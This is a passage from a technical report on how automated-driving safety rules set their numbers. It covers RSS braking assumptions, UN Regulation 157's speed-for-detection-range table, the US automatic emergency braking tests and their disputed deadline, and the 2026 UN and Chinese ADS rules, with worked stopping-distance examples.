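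That is a good answer to false alarms, including in self-driving cars. It does less to shorten the gaps, since gradual braking takes more road than full braking from the start. The paper also estimates that such a system would prevent about 99 percent of front-to-rear crashes, but this estimate is based on assumed failure rates rather than a road trial.

### Who chooses the values

The largest disagreement is over b_max, the hardest braking to expect from the car in front. Intel's software uses 8 m/s². German rules let an automated car assume a maximum of 10 m/s², one of only two such numbers that the IEEE overview found in any regulation in early 2022. Intel notes that modern cars can reach 12 m/s². With the other settings from the dry-road example, a car travelling at 30 m/s with a response time of half a second would need a following distance of 83, 94 or 102 metres, respectively.

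Suppose the rule assumes the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², but it brakes at 10 m/s². If everything else is as bad as RSS allows, the rear car needs about 11 metres more than it has to stop, and it hits the front car at roughly 34 km/h despite having followed every rule. Mobileye's target for its driving decisions is zero failures, and this crash would not count as one. The assumed braking limit therefore determines both who is at risk and which crashes count against the maker, which is a strong reason not to let makers choose it alone.

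Mobileye largely agrees, saying that regulators should define "reasonable risk" and set the balance between safety and usefulness in each territory. In practice, companies have done much of this work. Intel (2019) announced that it would chair the Chinese group that would define RSS thresholds for the country's traffic. The group's members included universities and a Beijing planning committee. The China ITS Industry Alliance later approved a standard based on RSS, according to Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety*. In May 2026, all eight voting members of the IEEE group were companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber. Regulators such as the US Department of Transportation attended occasionally as observers.

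Carmakers and a public body could each set some of the values. Carmakers know things that regulators need, such as how long their computers take to respond and how their cars brake in the rain. They could declare the response time and b_min of their own cars for each environment, and an inspector could test them. The public body could set the values for other people's braking, acceleration and walking speed for all carmakers. Competing cars on the same street would then at least share the same assumptions about other road users, such as a child between parked cars.

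That body would need far more data than researchers have used so far. The value of b_max depends on rare, violent braking, which short recordings seldom include. Even if none of the 223 near crashes in Shanghai had involved braking above a proposed limit, the true share of near crashes that do could, by the usual statistical standards, still be more than one percent. Showing that the share is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 emergencies, none with braking above the limit. Setting a separate value for wet roads would take another 3,000 emergencies in the rain.

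Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggested in *Vision Zero* that maps built from data collected by many customers' cars could record how people behave on every road and help regulators write rules for each one, for example by identifying school zones automatically. Only a source that large seems likely to record enough emergencies to set the limits. But the records would belong to a company that has to meet those limits. A regulator could ask for the raw braking events and compare a sample with drone recordings such as highD, which do not come from a carmaker's fleet. However, highD covers only the main stretches of German motorways.

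## UN Regulation 157: motorway limits tied to detection range

United Nations Regulation 157 contains numbers that governments have agreed on, unlike RSS, which leaves them to whoever applies it. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways without the driver's help. Its central rule bases the car's maximum speed on how far away the system can recognise an obstacle. The rule sets no limit on latency, but a system that takes a long time to recognise obstacles has to drive more slowly.

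### Where the system may drive

The current version of the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) itself prescribes much of the operational design domain (ODD). A driver can switch the system on only where the road is closed to pedestrians and cyclists and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The driver must stay belted in the driving seat, ready to take over. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the system brings the car to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

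The first version of UN Regulation 157 took effect in January 2021 and limited speed to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' amendment tracker, *UN R157*. *ALKS*, by the Dutch approval authority RDW, describes that version as mainly a traffic jam assistant. Amendments in force since 4 January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. To exceed 60 km/h, a system must be able to change lanes by itself when it has to stop, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

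United Nations treaty records list 57 parties that apply the regulation, including the European Union, Britain and Japan but not the United States or China. None of the four supplements adopted between 2023 and 2025 changed the speed and range requirements, judging by their summaries on GlobalAutoRegs.

The United Nations has circulated a broader draft regulation on ADSs, numbered 185. It will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months of 30 July 2026. Regulation 157 would remain alongside it. Delegates were due to vote in June 2026 on a proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, under which Regulation 157 would not apply to lane keeping systems already approved under the new regulation. Manufacturers of these systems could then choose which regulation to follow.

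### The range table

The permitted driving speed depends on the forward detection range that the manufacturer declares. The regulation defines this range as the distance at which the system can "reliably recognise a target" and generate a control signal, allowing for sensor ageing. The first two columns below come from the regulation. The others apply the stopping-distance formula, using the same 5 m/s² deceleration as the regulation's figures.

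| Maximum driving speed | Minimum range | Braking distance | Distance left | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 27.8 m | 18.2 m | 1.09 s |
| 70 km/h | 50 m | 37.8 m | 12.2 m | 0.63 s |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49.4 m | 10.6 m | 0.48 s |
| 90 km/h | 75 m | 62.5 m | 12.5 m | 0.50 s |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77.2 m | 12.8 m | 0.46 s |
| 110 km/h | 110 m | 93.4 m | 16.6 m | 0.54 s |
| 120 km/h | 130 m | 111.1 m | 18.9 m | 0.57 s |
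| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130.4 m | 19.6 m | 0.54 s |

The car has roughly half a second left over at 70 km/h and above. At 60 km/h it has twice that, perhaps because the 46-metre detection range was kept from the regulation's first version. That distance would fit a half-second delay followed by braking at 3.7 m/s², a value the regulation uses elsewhere.

By the time the car comes within the declared range of an obstacle, the system has already recognised it and generated its control signal, so the remaining half-second mainly covers the time the brakes take to build up force. A car whose braking builds up steadily over 0.6 seconds needs about the same distance to stop as one that brakes fully after a 0.3-second delay.

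### Driving speed as the price of delay

Time spent confirming a detection therefore reduces the range that the maker can declare. If a car's sensors first pick up a stationary vehicle 170 metres ahead, the car keeps getting closer to it while the software confirms that it is there.

| Time to recognise the vehicle | Range left to declare | Highest permitted driving speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 152 m | 130 km/h |
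| 1 s | 136 m | 123 km/h |
| 2 s | 109 m | 110 km/h |
| 3 s | 88 m | 99 km/h |

Waiting 0.4 seconds for a fifth lidar frame would not reduce the maximum speed of this maker's car. Waiting one second would reduce it by 7 km/h, and waiting two seconds would reduce it by 20 km/h. The maker can choose any row in the table, and an inspector needs to know only the distance at which the car recognises the target.

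Tying speed to detection range has an advantage over both a fixed latency limit and the RSS formula, which count delay but don't credit any improvement in detection that comes with it. Under the regulation, a slower detector can allow a higher driving speed if it recognises things from further away. In Gog and colleagues' test with a pedestrian replica, the faster detector had a range of 40 metres, which would be too short even at 60 km/h. The slower one had a range of 72 metres. If it took a full second to produce a result at 70 km/h, the car would still be more than 52 metres away, and the table requires 50.

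A delay in recognition matters very little in slow traffic, though. At 60 km/h, the car in the example could take more than seven seconds to recognise the stationary vehicle and still have 46 metres left. In a traffic jam, the behaviour of nearby vehicles limits the delay, and the regulation covers this with separate requirements.

### When range or grip falls

The regulation distinguishes the maximum speed that the manufacturer declares for the best conditions from the maximum that the system may use at a given moment, which depends on the environment and on what the sensors can currently do. At any speed up to the current maximum, the system must be able to stop in time for a stationary vehicle, a stationary person or a blocked lane.

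The regulation accepts that a car cannot always have its full range or brake at 5 m/s², for example on a slippery road. The system then has to lower its maximum driving speed to match. If visibility is too poor, it can also refuse to start or hand control back to the driver. The regulation gives no table for these conditions, but the stopping-distance formula gives one. With 0.54 seconds of delay, as at 130 km/h in the range table, the limits are:

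| Actual range | Braking at 5 m/s² | Braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 130 km/h | 102 km/h |
| 80 m | 93 km/h | 73 km/h |
| 40 m | 63 km/h | 50 km/h |

This duty would have limited the automated car to about 93 km/h on the foggy motorway described in the first section, where a stationary car was 80 metres ahead.

The system may operate only on certain types of road. On those roads, the limit varies continuously with two physical quantities, so the regulation does not need to divide conditions into categories. Koopman and colleagues' approach would need a separate micro-ODD for each combination of fog and ice, and a rule for switching between them.

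The car must still determine its own detection range and grip. The regulation requires the system to check itself continuously, for example by confirming that it has detected an object at or beyond the declared range at least once since starting. That would reveal a dead sensor or a dirty lens, but it is much less useful for detecting fog that the car enters an hour later. In thick fog, a lack of distant detections could mean either that the road is empty or that the system can't detect what is there. Roadside signs and barriers at known distances would help if they were about as hard to detect as a person or a motorcycle, but they are usually easier to detect because they are large and made to be visible.

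Grip is even harder to assess, because a car learns how slippery the road is mainly by braking, accelerating or skidding, and it may do none of these before it reaches an icy bridge. The manufacturer has to show its strategies for handling these conditions to the technical service, the organisation that tests vehicles for the approval authority. Two technical services could reasonably disagree about how much warning of ice is enough.

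### Following distances and cut-ins

The system must keep a minimum gap behind the vehicle ahead. Up to 60 km/h, the regulation sets this gap as a time, which for cars rises from 1.0 second at 7 km/h to 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, at 60 km/h. Lorries and buses must leave 2.4 seconds at 60 km/h. Intel's suggested RSS settings would require about 52 metres for a car at that speed, nearly double the UN figure.

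Above 60 km/h, national traffic law sets the gap a car must keep from the vehicle ahead. A car may have to change its gap when it crosses a border, even if the motorway and the weather stay the same. Where a country's law gives no figure, the regulation doesn't supply one. In September 2026 a UN working group backed a supplement that would require manufacturers active in several countries to explain how the system identifies each country's traffic rules. The supplement goes to a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

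The system must also avoid hitting a leading vehicle that brakes as hard as it can. If that vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and the automated car at 6 m/s², the automated car must be braking within about 1.25 seconds at 60 km/h with the 26.7-metre gap. At 130 km/h, with the 65-metre gap recommended under the German half-the-speedometer rule, it must be braking within about 1.05 seconds.

A vehicle that cuts in can remove the gap before the automated car has any chance to restore it, so the regulation excuses some collisions. It does this with a formula based on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The system must avoid the collision if, once the other vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking,

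time to collision > v_rel/(2 × 6) + 0.35

where v_rel is the closing speed in metres per second and the result is in seconds. Multiplying both sides by v_rel turns this into the stopping-distance formula, with the closing speed in place of the driving speed, braking at 6 m/s² and a latency of 0.35 seconds. The duty applies only if the other vehicle keeps a constant, lower driving speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

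If an automated car travels at 100 km/h and another car moves into its lane at 64 km/h, the closing speed is 10 m/s. The time to collision has to exceed 1.18 seconds, so the gap must be more than 11.8 metres. In the tightest case, the system has 0.72 + 0.35 = 1.07 seconds between the first visible movement and full braking.

Uber's one-second wait would have used up almost all of that. If a system took 1.5 seconds in this example, it would have only 4 metres of the gap left when it began braking at 6 m/s², and it would hit the other car at a closing speed of about 26 km/h. There would still be time for a fifth lidar frame, with about two thirds of a second to spare. The cut-in formula therefore allows much less delay than the range table, which allowed several seconds in slow traffic.

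### People on the motorway

People sometimes get out of broken-down cars on these roads, even though pedestrians should not be there. The regulation requires the system to avoid hitting someone who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, if the car is travelling at 60 km/h or less and would otherwise hit the person with roughly the middle of its front. When the car is travelling above 60 km/h, the system only needs to have "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision".

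Even the firm duty requires some prediction. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a person walking at 5 km/h takes 1.26 seconds to get from the edge to the middle. A car at 60 km/h covers 21 metres in that time, but needs almost 28 metres to stop when braking at 5 m/s². Emergency braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in about 17 metres, so a system that waited until the person entered the lane would have 0.2 seconds to respond. In practice, the system has to react while the person is still in the next lane or on the hard shoulder. Uber's software failed to do this in Tempe, though that crash would have fallen outside the firm duty even on a motorway, because Herzberg was walking at about 6 km/h and the car was travelling at over 70 km/h.

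The looser wording for higher driving speeds is understandable. At 130 km/h, a car that needs 150 metres to stop would have to react about four seconds before it reached the crossing point. The person crossing would then still be nearly 6 metres from the middle of the lane, which might be beyond the far edge of the hard shoulder. A car that braked for everyone at that distance would brake for most people standing beside a broken-down vehicle, and another vehicle might hit it from behind.

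At every permitted driving speed, the car must stop for a stationary road user, such as a person standing in the lane. The regulation is vaguer about cases where the car must also predict what a person will do. A manufacturer could meet the vaguer requirement by making the car slow down whenever someone is near the carriageway, or it could propose something far weaker, and the approval authority would have to judge whether that was enough. Track tests with a walking pedestrian are compulsory only up to 60 km/h. Above that, the authority decides whether they are justified.

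### The careful and competent driver

In situations these rules do not cover, the system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. An annex contains two mathematical models of such a driver, which approval authorities can use to decide whether a collision was preventable.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| When it notices a cut-in | The other vehicle's centre is 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | The vehicle moves sideways and the two paths appear to conflict |
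| Time to judge the risk | 0.4 s | None added |
| Reaction time | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Hardest braking | 7.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Time to reach it | 0.6 s | About 0.5 s |

The first driver model only responds by braking hard, while the second can start braking gently when the gap is getting short, before it becomes critical. To do this, the second model grades the danger from 0 to 1 using two measures.

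The first measure assumes the vehicle ahead might brake at 7 m/s². It is 0 if the driver could still stop comfortably, at 4 m/s², and reaches 1 when only the hardest braking would be enough. The second measure assumes the vehicle ahead keeps its current speed. While only the first measure is above zero, the driver brakes at up to 4 m/s², in proportion to the danger. When the second also rises above zero, the braking increases from 4 towards 6 m/s².

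The first measure works much like RSS but does not assume that the rear car accelerates during its response time. For two cars at 30 m/s, it starts to rise at a gap of about 75 metres and reaches its maximum at about 35. The RSS example for a dry road required 83 metres with a response time of half a second, and treated any shorter gap as unsafe. So the second model's driver reacts gradually as the gap shrinks, which is probably closer to what people do.

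The two models can give different results for the same cut-in. In the earlier example with a closing speed of 10 m/s, suppose the other car is 1.8 metres wide, starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane and drifts across at 1 m/s. The first driver starts braking about 1.5 seconds after the drift begins and avoids a collision if the starting gap was at least 25 metres. The second starts braking after 0.75 seconds, goes on to brake at the full 6 m/s² and needs a starting gap of only about 18 metres. The cut-in formula in the main text corresponds to a starting gap of about 23 metres.

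With a gap of 20 metres, then, an authority using the first model would call the collision unpreventable, while one using the second would expect the system to avoid it. The extra anticipation matters much more here than the weaker brakes. The system must also distinguish lane changes from slight drift, because otherwise it would often brake for vehicles that were staying in their lanes. The first model uses a threshold of 0.375 metres to filter out such drift.

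Software for the second model is openly available, so an outsider can rerun an authority's calculation. The annex offers both models as optional guidance and notes that an automated system may prevent some collisions that a person could not. The general duty also goes further than either model, since the system must avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another.

For a standard that varies with the environment, the larger gap is that both models specify braking for a road with full grip, and neither changes the driver's reaction time in the dark, rain or fog. The annex lets an authority add friction, road curvature and lighting but gives no values for them. A careful driver in fog sees the other car later but has usually slowed down already. A fair benchmark would have to include both effects, or it might excuse a crash that a careful driver would have avoided by driving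 more slowly.

### What "reliably" means

The range table gives detection distances to the metre, but the regulation does not specify how often the system must recognise a target at a given distance to detect it "reliably".

The regulation does not define "reliably", and the choice of definition could change the permitted speed by 25 km/h. In an invented example, a system recognises a stationary motorcycle by the time it is 150 metres away in 90 percent of approaches, by 120 metres in 99 percent and by 100 metres in 99.9 percent. The table would allow the car 130 km/h if "reliably" means 90 percent of approaches, 115 km/h if it means 99 percent and 105 km/h if it means 99.9 percent. Because the table lowers the limit for later detection but not for more frequent errors, a manufacturer that wants a higher driving speed can either improve its detector or accept less certainty.

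The track test would not expose the difference. The technical service has to check the forward range with motorcycle and pedestrian targets, placed in the car's own lane and at the outer edges of the lanes beside it. That requires at least six approaches, and more if the system changes lanes. The regulation doesn't specify how many times to repeat them. A system that missed one target in ten would pass all six runs about half the time. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below one in 100, the service would need about 300 runs without a miss for each target in each kind of weather.

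The regulation also tests for false alarms. The car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. The technical service checks this with an empty lane ahead, with a car ahead and with a motorcycle ahead. The test stops a maker from achieving a long detection range by treating every small object on the road as an obstacle, but it would not catch rare false alarms, such as a system braking for a bridge's shadow once a week.

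Under Regulation 157, the maker must show that missed and false detections create no unreasonable risk, and that the car is no more dangerous overall than a manually driven one. It must also describe how it keeps a single perception error from becoming hazardous. But the maker supplies both the acceptance criteria and the evidence, and the authority only spot-checks them. Two makers could declare a detection range of 150 metres with quite different error rates, and the range table would not show the difference.

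The regulation requires a data recorder, but an investigator could not use it to compare the declared range with the real one. The recorder doesn't have to store the distance at which the system recognised the obstacle. It records when an emergency manoeuvre starts and ends, but only to an accuracy of one second, and the delays in the range table are about half that.

A better definition would give a miss rate and a false-alarm rate, both measured with the same settings. Otherwise a maker could use a sensitive setting for the range test and a less sensitive one for the manhole lid test. The miss rate should also cover the vehicle's whole approach to an object rather than single sensor frames. If errors were independent, a system that recognises 90 percent of targets in any one frame would have a 99.9 percent chance of recognising a target at least once in three frames. But errors often aren't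 independent, because whatever makes an object hard to recognise in one frame, such as an unusual shape or poor contrast, is usually still there in the next.

Choosing the acceptable miss rate is the harder research problem, because it depends on how often cars meet such obstacles. Suppose an automated car meets an unexpected stationary obstacle once in 100,000 km. If it missed one in 100, it would fail once in 10 million km, or about once in 77,000 hours at 130 km/h. Not every miss would kill someone, since the car might still recognise the obstacle late and slow down. But American drivers have fatal accidents only about once in a million hours. To fail no more often than that, the system could miss only about one obstacle in 1,300, and demonstrating this would take nearly 4,000 approaches without a miss. In fog, stationary vehicles are probably more common and harder to see, so the acceptable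 miss rate would be lower, and the test runs would also be hardest to stage.

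## The US automatic braking rule: tests by speed and light

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 governs automatic emergency braking in cars with human drivers, not ADSs. Under the final rule, which NHTSA published in May 2024, new cars and light trucks must warn the driver of an imminent collision, brake if the driver doesn't, and brake harder if the driver brakes too weakly. The standard is useful here because it limits both misses and false alarms in tests that specify the driving speed and light.

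### The tests

The rule (Federal Register, 2024) requires a car to brake automatically for a vehicle ahead at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, and for a pedestrian at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h, but does not require it to avoid a collision throughout those ranges. In the track tests, which cover a narrower range of speeds, the car must not touch the target.

The tests with a dummy vehicle take place in daylight. If the dummy vehicle is stationary, the car approaches at 10 to 80 km/h and brakes by itself, or at 70 to 100 km/h with some braking by the driver. If the dummy vehicle is moving slowly, the first range narrows to 40 to 80 km/h. If the dummy vehicle is braking at 0.3 to 0.5 g (3 to 5 m/s²), the car follows 12 to 40 metres behind at either 50 or 80 km/h.

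The pedestrian tests also vary the light. In 2023 NHTSA ran them on six recent models, from BMW, Ford, Hyundai, Mazda, Nissan and Toyota. The table shows how many of the six avoided the pedestrian dummy at the top speed of each test. A dash means there is no such test.

| Pedestrian dummy | Driving speeds | Daylight | Dark, low beams | Dark, high beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses from the right, a quarter of the way across the car's front | 10–60 km/h | 3 | – | – |
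| Crosses from the right, to the middle | 10–60 km/h | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Crosses quickly from the left, to the middle | 10–60 km/h | 4 | – | – |
| Crosses from behind other vehicles | 10–50 km/h | 3 | – | – |
| Stands in the road | 10–55 km/h | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Walks along the road | 10–65 km/h | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The headlamp setting mattered more than darkness itself. All six cars avoided the standing dummy at 55 km/h with high beams on, but with low beams, one of them avoided it only at speeds up to 20 km/h. If the rule had required only a test in the dark, manufacturers could have passed it using high beams.

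In one false-alarm test, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover trenches in the road. In the other, it drives between two parked vehicles. Its automatic braking must not exceed 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) in either test.

### Setting the threshold

An invented example shows how a maker can fail either group of tests. Suppose the software scores each object from 0 to 100 on how likely it is to be a real hazard. Once the score passes a threshold, the car brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds. On low beams, the score of a standing dummy rises by two points per metre as the car approaches, from 35 at 40 metres to 75 at 20 metres. The steel plate reflects radar strongly, and its score peaks at 60.

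| Threshold | Steel plate | Dummy, car at 60 km/h | Dummy, car at 70 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Brakes hard (fails) | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 65 | Ignores it | Stops in time | Hits it at 30 km/h |
| 75 | Ignores it | Hits it at 22 km/h | Hits it at 44 km/h |

At 60 km/h the car needs 22.4 metres to stop, and any threshold between about 60 and 70 makes it brake for the dummy but not for the plate. At 70 km/h it needs 29.5 metres, and at that distance the dummy scores only 56. No threshold works at this speed, because one low enough to stop the car before the dummy also makes it brake for the plate. The rule doesn't test a standing pedestrian at 70 km/h, but the same conflict can occur in any test where the evidence builds up as the car gets closer. Uber's decision to suppress braking in Tempe, for fear of false alarms, was a step towards the bottom row.

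A better detector would widen the gap between the two scores. The maker could also have the car brake in stages, since the false-alarm tests allow gentle braking. If the car in the middle row began braking at 2.4 m/s² when the score passed 30, it would stop from 70 km/h about a metre short of the dummy. It would also slow slightly for the plate, and probably for many other harmless things, without breaking the rule.

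### Misses that come and go

In the 2023 tests with a dummy vehicle, the BMW avoided a stationary target from 50 km/h in four of five daylight runs. In the other, it barely braked and hit the target at 49.4 km/h. In the dark, it again hit the target once in five runs, at 44.2 km/h. It passed all five runs when NHTSA repeated the test with the strongest setting for regenerative braking, in which the electric motor slows the car.

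That makes two misses in 15 runs. If the true rate is about that high, the car would complete five runs without a miss roughly half the time. The BMW's misses look more like occasional failures to recognise the target than the result of a threshold set slightly too high, which would more likely cause late braking in every run. Another car did brake late every time, hitting the stationary target at 21 to 22 km/h in all three runs from 70 km/h.

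The Toyota avoided the stationary target at every speed up to 80 km/h, but it hit a braking target in three of five runs at 80 km/h. One car avoided the pedestrian dummy at every speed tested. Some of the others hit it at 10 km/h but avoided it at much higher speeds, so an inspector can't assume that a car that passes the fastest test would pass the slower ones.

In tests of six cars, darkness made little difference to braking for a stationary vehicle. This gives some support to running that test only in daylight, but six cars is a small sample, and 43 percent of fatal rear-end crashes in 2019 happened in the dark.

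### The carmakers' objections

Carmakers supported automatic braking but thought the tests too strict. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, told NHTSA that a ban on any contact was impracticable. It warned of more false alarms, unstable vehicles and less authority for the driver. Several companies preferred to forbid contact at lower speeds but allow it at higher speeds if the car had slowed enough. The suppliers ZF and Aptiv agreed that the ban was impracticable, but Luminar, a lidar supplier, said existing technology could meet the requirement.

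The harder a car brakes for a false alarm, the greater the danger to the car behind. Suppose two cars travel at 100 km/h, one second apart, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the rear car hits the front one at a closing speed of about 43 km/h. If the front car brakes at only 0.25 g, the driver behind can brake at a moderate 5 m/s² after the same delay and lose less than six metres of the 28-metre gap. The limit in the false-alarm tests is therefore sensible.

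However, two false-alarm tests are very few. A car that braked hard for no reason once every 10,000 km would almost certainly pass both. A car can fail the no-contact tests in many more ways, so a maker who is unsure where to set the braking threshold has a reason to set it low. The carmakers have a point, but it supports adding false-alarm tests as much as weakening the no-contact tests.

NHTSA met some of the objections. The proposal had no upper limit on the driving speeds at which the system must work, but the final rule set the limits at 145 and 73 km/h. It also gave makers about five years to comply, instead of the proposed three or four, though they had asked for as many as eight. But NHTSA kept the ban on contact, arguing that many cars from 2019 and 2020 had repeatedly avoided the targets even at higher speeds than its earlier tests required. It also kept the false-alarm tests after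 considering whether to replace them with documents describing the maker's precautions or a requirement to store data.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the rule as signed, estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives a year and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries. It estimates the cost at $354 million a year in 2020 dollars, assuming that most cars need only new software and five percent need an extra radar. The cost will be higher if the darkness tests require better sensors, but it would have to be more than 17 times as high to exceed the lower estimate of the benefits, $6.18 billion.

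### The deadline and the lawsuit

In November 2024, NHTSA answered the carmakers' petitions with changes that left the rule largely unchanged. The Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review the rule in January 2025. According to Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the court put the case on hold that February at the government's request, and it was still on hold in April 2026.

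On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal's formal publication, and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts a new one, although the title of the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* suggests a final decision. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models still struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speeds and in low light. NHTSA also asked for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking, which reopens part of the argument it had settled in 2024.

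Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and notes that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 makers have fitted it to nearly all their vehicles up to 10,000 pounds under a voluntary pledge. This is weak evidence that those cars could pass the new tests, because the pledge covers only speeds up to 40 km/h and most deaths happen above that. The car that avoided every pedestrian dummy in 2023 is better evidence that the standard can be met, at least for pedestrians. NHTSA estimates that a two-year delay could eventually lead to more than 700 deaths, though fewer if many makers comply early.

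### Outside the list

A fixed list of tests keeps the main advantages of a single fixed limit. Inspectors can check it easily, a car can't avoid it by misjudging its surroundings, and makers know years ahead what their cars must do.

Most of the listed test conditions are ranges, so a maker can't prepare only for 40 and 60 km/h when the inspector may choose 53. The test with a braking vehicle, however, uses exactly 50 or 80 km/h. Above the tested ranges, the duty to brake becomes vague. In 2019, 47 percent of the pedestrians killed by the fronts of light vehicles died on roads with limits of 45 mph (72 km/h) or more, but the fastest pedestrian test is at 65 km/h. About 26 percent died where the limit was at least 50 mph, and the rule doesn't require a car driving at such a limit to brake for pedestrians. Elaine Herzberg's crash would have been just within the speeds at which braking is required,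 but above the tests for a person crossing, which stop at 60 km/h.

The tests include no rain, fog or low sun, and the final rule requires automatic braking only in the environmental conditions of the tests. If the system reduces its own performance below the standard, it must switch on a warning light. A warning is reasonable when a person is driving, but an ADS would have to slow down or stop instead, as UN Regulation 157 requires.

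NHTSA's crash figures partly justify leaving rain and fog out of the tests. Only 14 percent of fatal rear-end crashes happened in weather that was neither clear nor cloudy. But people do little of their driving in rain or fog, so the risk per kilometre may still be high.

### How many tests are enough

NHTSA will face the same problem with automated driving systems (ADSs). In a planned rulemaking listed by the Office of Management and Budget, it would ask the public how to assess them. NHTSA expects to settle on tests that are objective, practicable and repeatable, and that account for where each system drives.

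Six driving speeds, four kinds of weather, four paths for the pedestrian, three light settings and three sets of clothing make 864 conditions. Software testers often cover only every pair of values, such as fog with low beams, which a few dozen well-chosen runs could do here. But the dangerous case may need three values at once, such as dark clothing, rain and low beams, and covering every set of three takes at least 96 conditions. If a car missed as often as the BMW did, an inspector would need 21 runs in a condition to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a miss, so testing all 96 would take about 2,000 runs for each model.

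Inspectors could do fewer test runs by concentrating on the speeds where a car begins to fail. This works if performance gets steadily worse as the test gets harder, but some cars hit a pedestrian dummy at 10 km/h and avoided it at higher speeds. Researchers could find out how common such exceptions are by testing a few cars exhaustively, then checking how many of the failures a shorter list of tests would have caught.

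Tuning a braking system to the listed tests is harder to prevent than cheating. Volkswagen's software had to recognise a test in order to cheat, but a maker can tune a braking system just by training its detector mainly on the official dummy. NHTSA specifies the dummy's size, posture, appearance and radar reflection to make tests repeatable, which also makes the dummy easy to train on. Secret tests would prevent this, but American law requires safety standards to be stated in objective terms, and a maker could fairly complain about failing a test it had never been told about. Publishing a range of clothing, body sizes and weather, and having the inspector choose from it at random, seems a better compromise.

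Researchers could also measure how much makers tune their cars to the tests. They would compare each car's miss rate in the listed conditions with its miss rate in slightly different ones, such as in light rain or with the dummy in another coat. Some gap is natural, because rain makes detection harder for every car. But if the gap were wider in models designed after the rule, even for changes that should hardly matter, such as the coat, makers would probably be tuning to the tests. The researchers would need to start before the deadline, while they can still buy new cars that weren't designed to pass the tests.

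## The 2026 UN rules and China's national standard

Unlike the American braking standard, which lists its tests in advance, the new United Nations rules for ADSs leave most of the choice of tests to the manufacturer. The manufacturer describes where its system will drive, chooses tests to match and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. A UN forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). There are two versions, Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26). China published its own mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, five weeks after the UN adoption.

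### Two treaties

The two UN texts cover much the same subjects, but for countries that check cars in different ways. Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 treaty on type approval, while GTR 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes China and the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. A late amendment to the GTR, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, replaced "approval authority" with "assessment" in one paragraph, presumably because some countries have no approval authority.

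Neither text binds carmakers everywhere. If Regulation 185 survives the objection period, which ends on 30 January 2027, it takes effect for every member of the 1958 treaty that hasn't opted out, according to the United Nations notice. Connected Automated Driving expected this to take about a month. Even then, a carmaker may have other routes to approval. The EU adopts UN regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to its own rules, according to a legal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

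GTR 26 has less force. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 treaty should start adding all or part of a GTR to its national rules, or give written notice that it can't. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm, says the United States "almost certainly will not" adopt GTR 26. Most of the GTR is too general to count as an objective standard under American law. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and will take comments until July 2027.

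### From the ODD to the safety case

The maker starts by describing the ODD. An outsider can check the description only if its limits are measurable, such as "rain up to 10 mm an hour" rather than "moderate rain". ASAM, a standards organisation for the car industry, is developing a machine-readable format for describing ODDs in measurable terms, so that a simulator can use the description directly.

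The maker works out from the ODD what the car must be able to do, such as giving way to someone on a crossing. It turns each ability into scenarios with particular speeds, positions and weather. An annex to Regulation 185 lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. (In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed that animals should count as road users. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects.) The maker runs its scenarios in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads, and must show that the simulation is credible.

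The safety case connects the results to the claim that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Narrower claims support this one, each with its own evidence. For example, the maker might claim that the car stops from 50 km/h for a pedestrian who steps out 19 metres ahead. The maker also needs a safety management system, which consists of procedures for finding hazards, controlling changes and learning from incidents. Auditors check it periodically. After the cars go on sale, the maker has to monitor them, report safety-relevant events and revise its list of hazards. The authority can demand demonstrations or further tests whenever it doubts a claim.

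### Duties without numbers

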